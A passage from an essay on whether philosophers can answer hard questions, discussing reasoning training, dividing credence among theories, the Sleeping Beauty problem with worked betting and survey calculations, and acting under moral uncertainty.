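Philosophers could take the difficulty seriously and still do little about it. *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser, argues that philosophers need better training in reasoning than scientists do, because scientists can often wait for overwhelming evidence while philosophers have to judge weak evidence correctly. He cites an online survey in which people with graduate training in philosophy averaged 1.32 out of 3 on a reflection test. MIT students averaged 2.18 in another study, though the comparison is rough because the samples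 were different. Muehlhauser also warns that people who learn about biases may use that knowledge only to attack views they dislike, so he recommends practice in being curious and in noticing one's own motives.

### Spreading belief and working anyway

People can divide their credence among several answers instead of choosing one or suspending judgement completely. A participant in the discussion with Wei Dai quoted Chalmers as giving 30% to panpsychism (the view that consciousness is present throughout nature), 30% to dualism, 10% to illusionism (the view that consciousness as we imagine it is an illusion) and 30% to something else. People who accept the limits claim have a special reason to reserve some credence for "something else", since the true answer may be one that nobody has thought of.

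Other people's opinions can help someone who accepts the claim divide their credence between 1/3 and 1/2, but they help less if many of those people copied a teacher. If each respondent in the 2020 survey had a 52% chance of being right, independently of the others, the thirders' lead of 119 to 80 would favor 1/3 by (0.52/0.48)<sup>39</sup>, or about 23 to 1. If each group of ten had instead copied one teacher, there would be only about 12 independent thirders and 8 independent halfers. Their opinions would favor 1/3 by about 1.4 to 1, which would justify a credence of about 58% in 1/3.

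People often don't need to choose an answer. Suppose Beauty wakes and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she considers only that ticket, it is worth 33 cents at a credence of 1/3 and 50 cents at a credence of 1/2. On either answer, she should buy it for 25 cents and refuse it at 60 cents. Her decision depends on which answer is right only when the price is between 33 and 50 cents. If she is 60% confident in the thirder's answer and 40% confident in the halfer's, she might pay up to 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.4 dollars.

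The same approach works for much of ethics. Utilitarians and Kantians both think you should pull a drowning child out of a pond, so you can do it without deciding between them. The approach doesn't help with the man on the footbridge, where they disagree. Averaging the two theories, as Beauty averages the two prices, would require a common unit for how wrong an act is under each theory, and there is no obvious one.

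Since nobody knows whether humans can answer the big questions, Chalmers recommends that philosophers work on the assumption that they can but haven't yet. He thinks people are still learning to do philosophy well, and that progress might become much faster once they reach a certain level of sophistication. They might first need new methods and a conceptual revolution or two.

People can work on this assumption without believing it, just as rescuers can search a hillside thoroughly while thinking the missing climber is probably elsewhere. Supporters of the limits claim can therefore adopt it too, though they might choose different work, since they would have more reason to look for ways to check philosophical arguments than to write another defense of 1/3.
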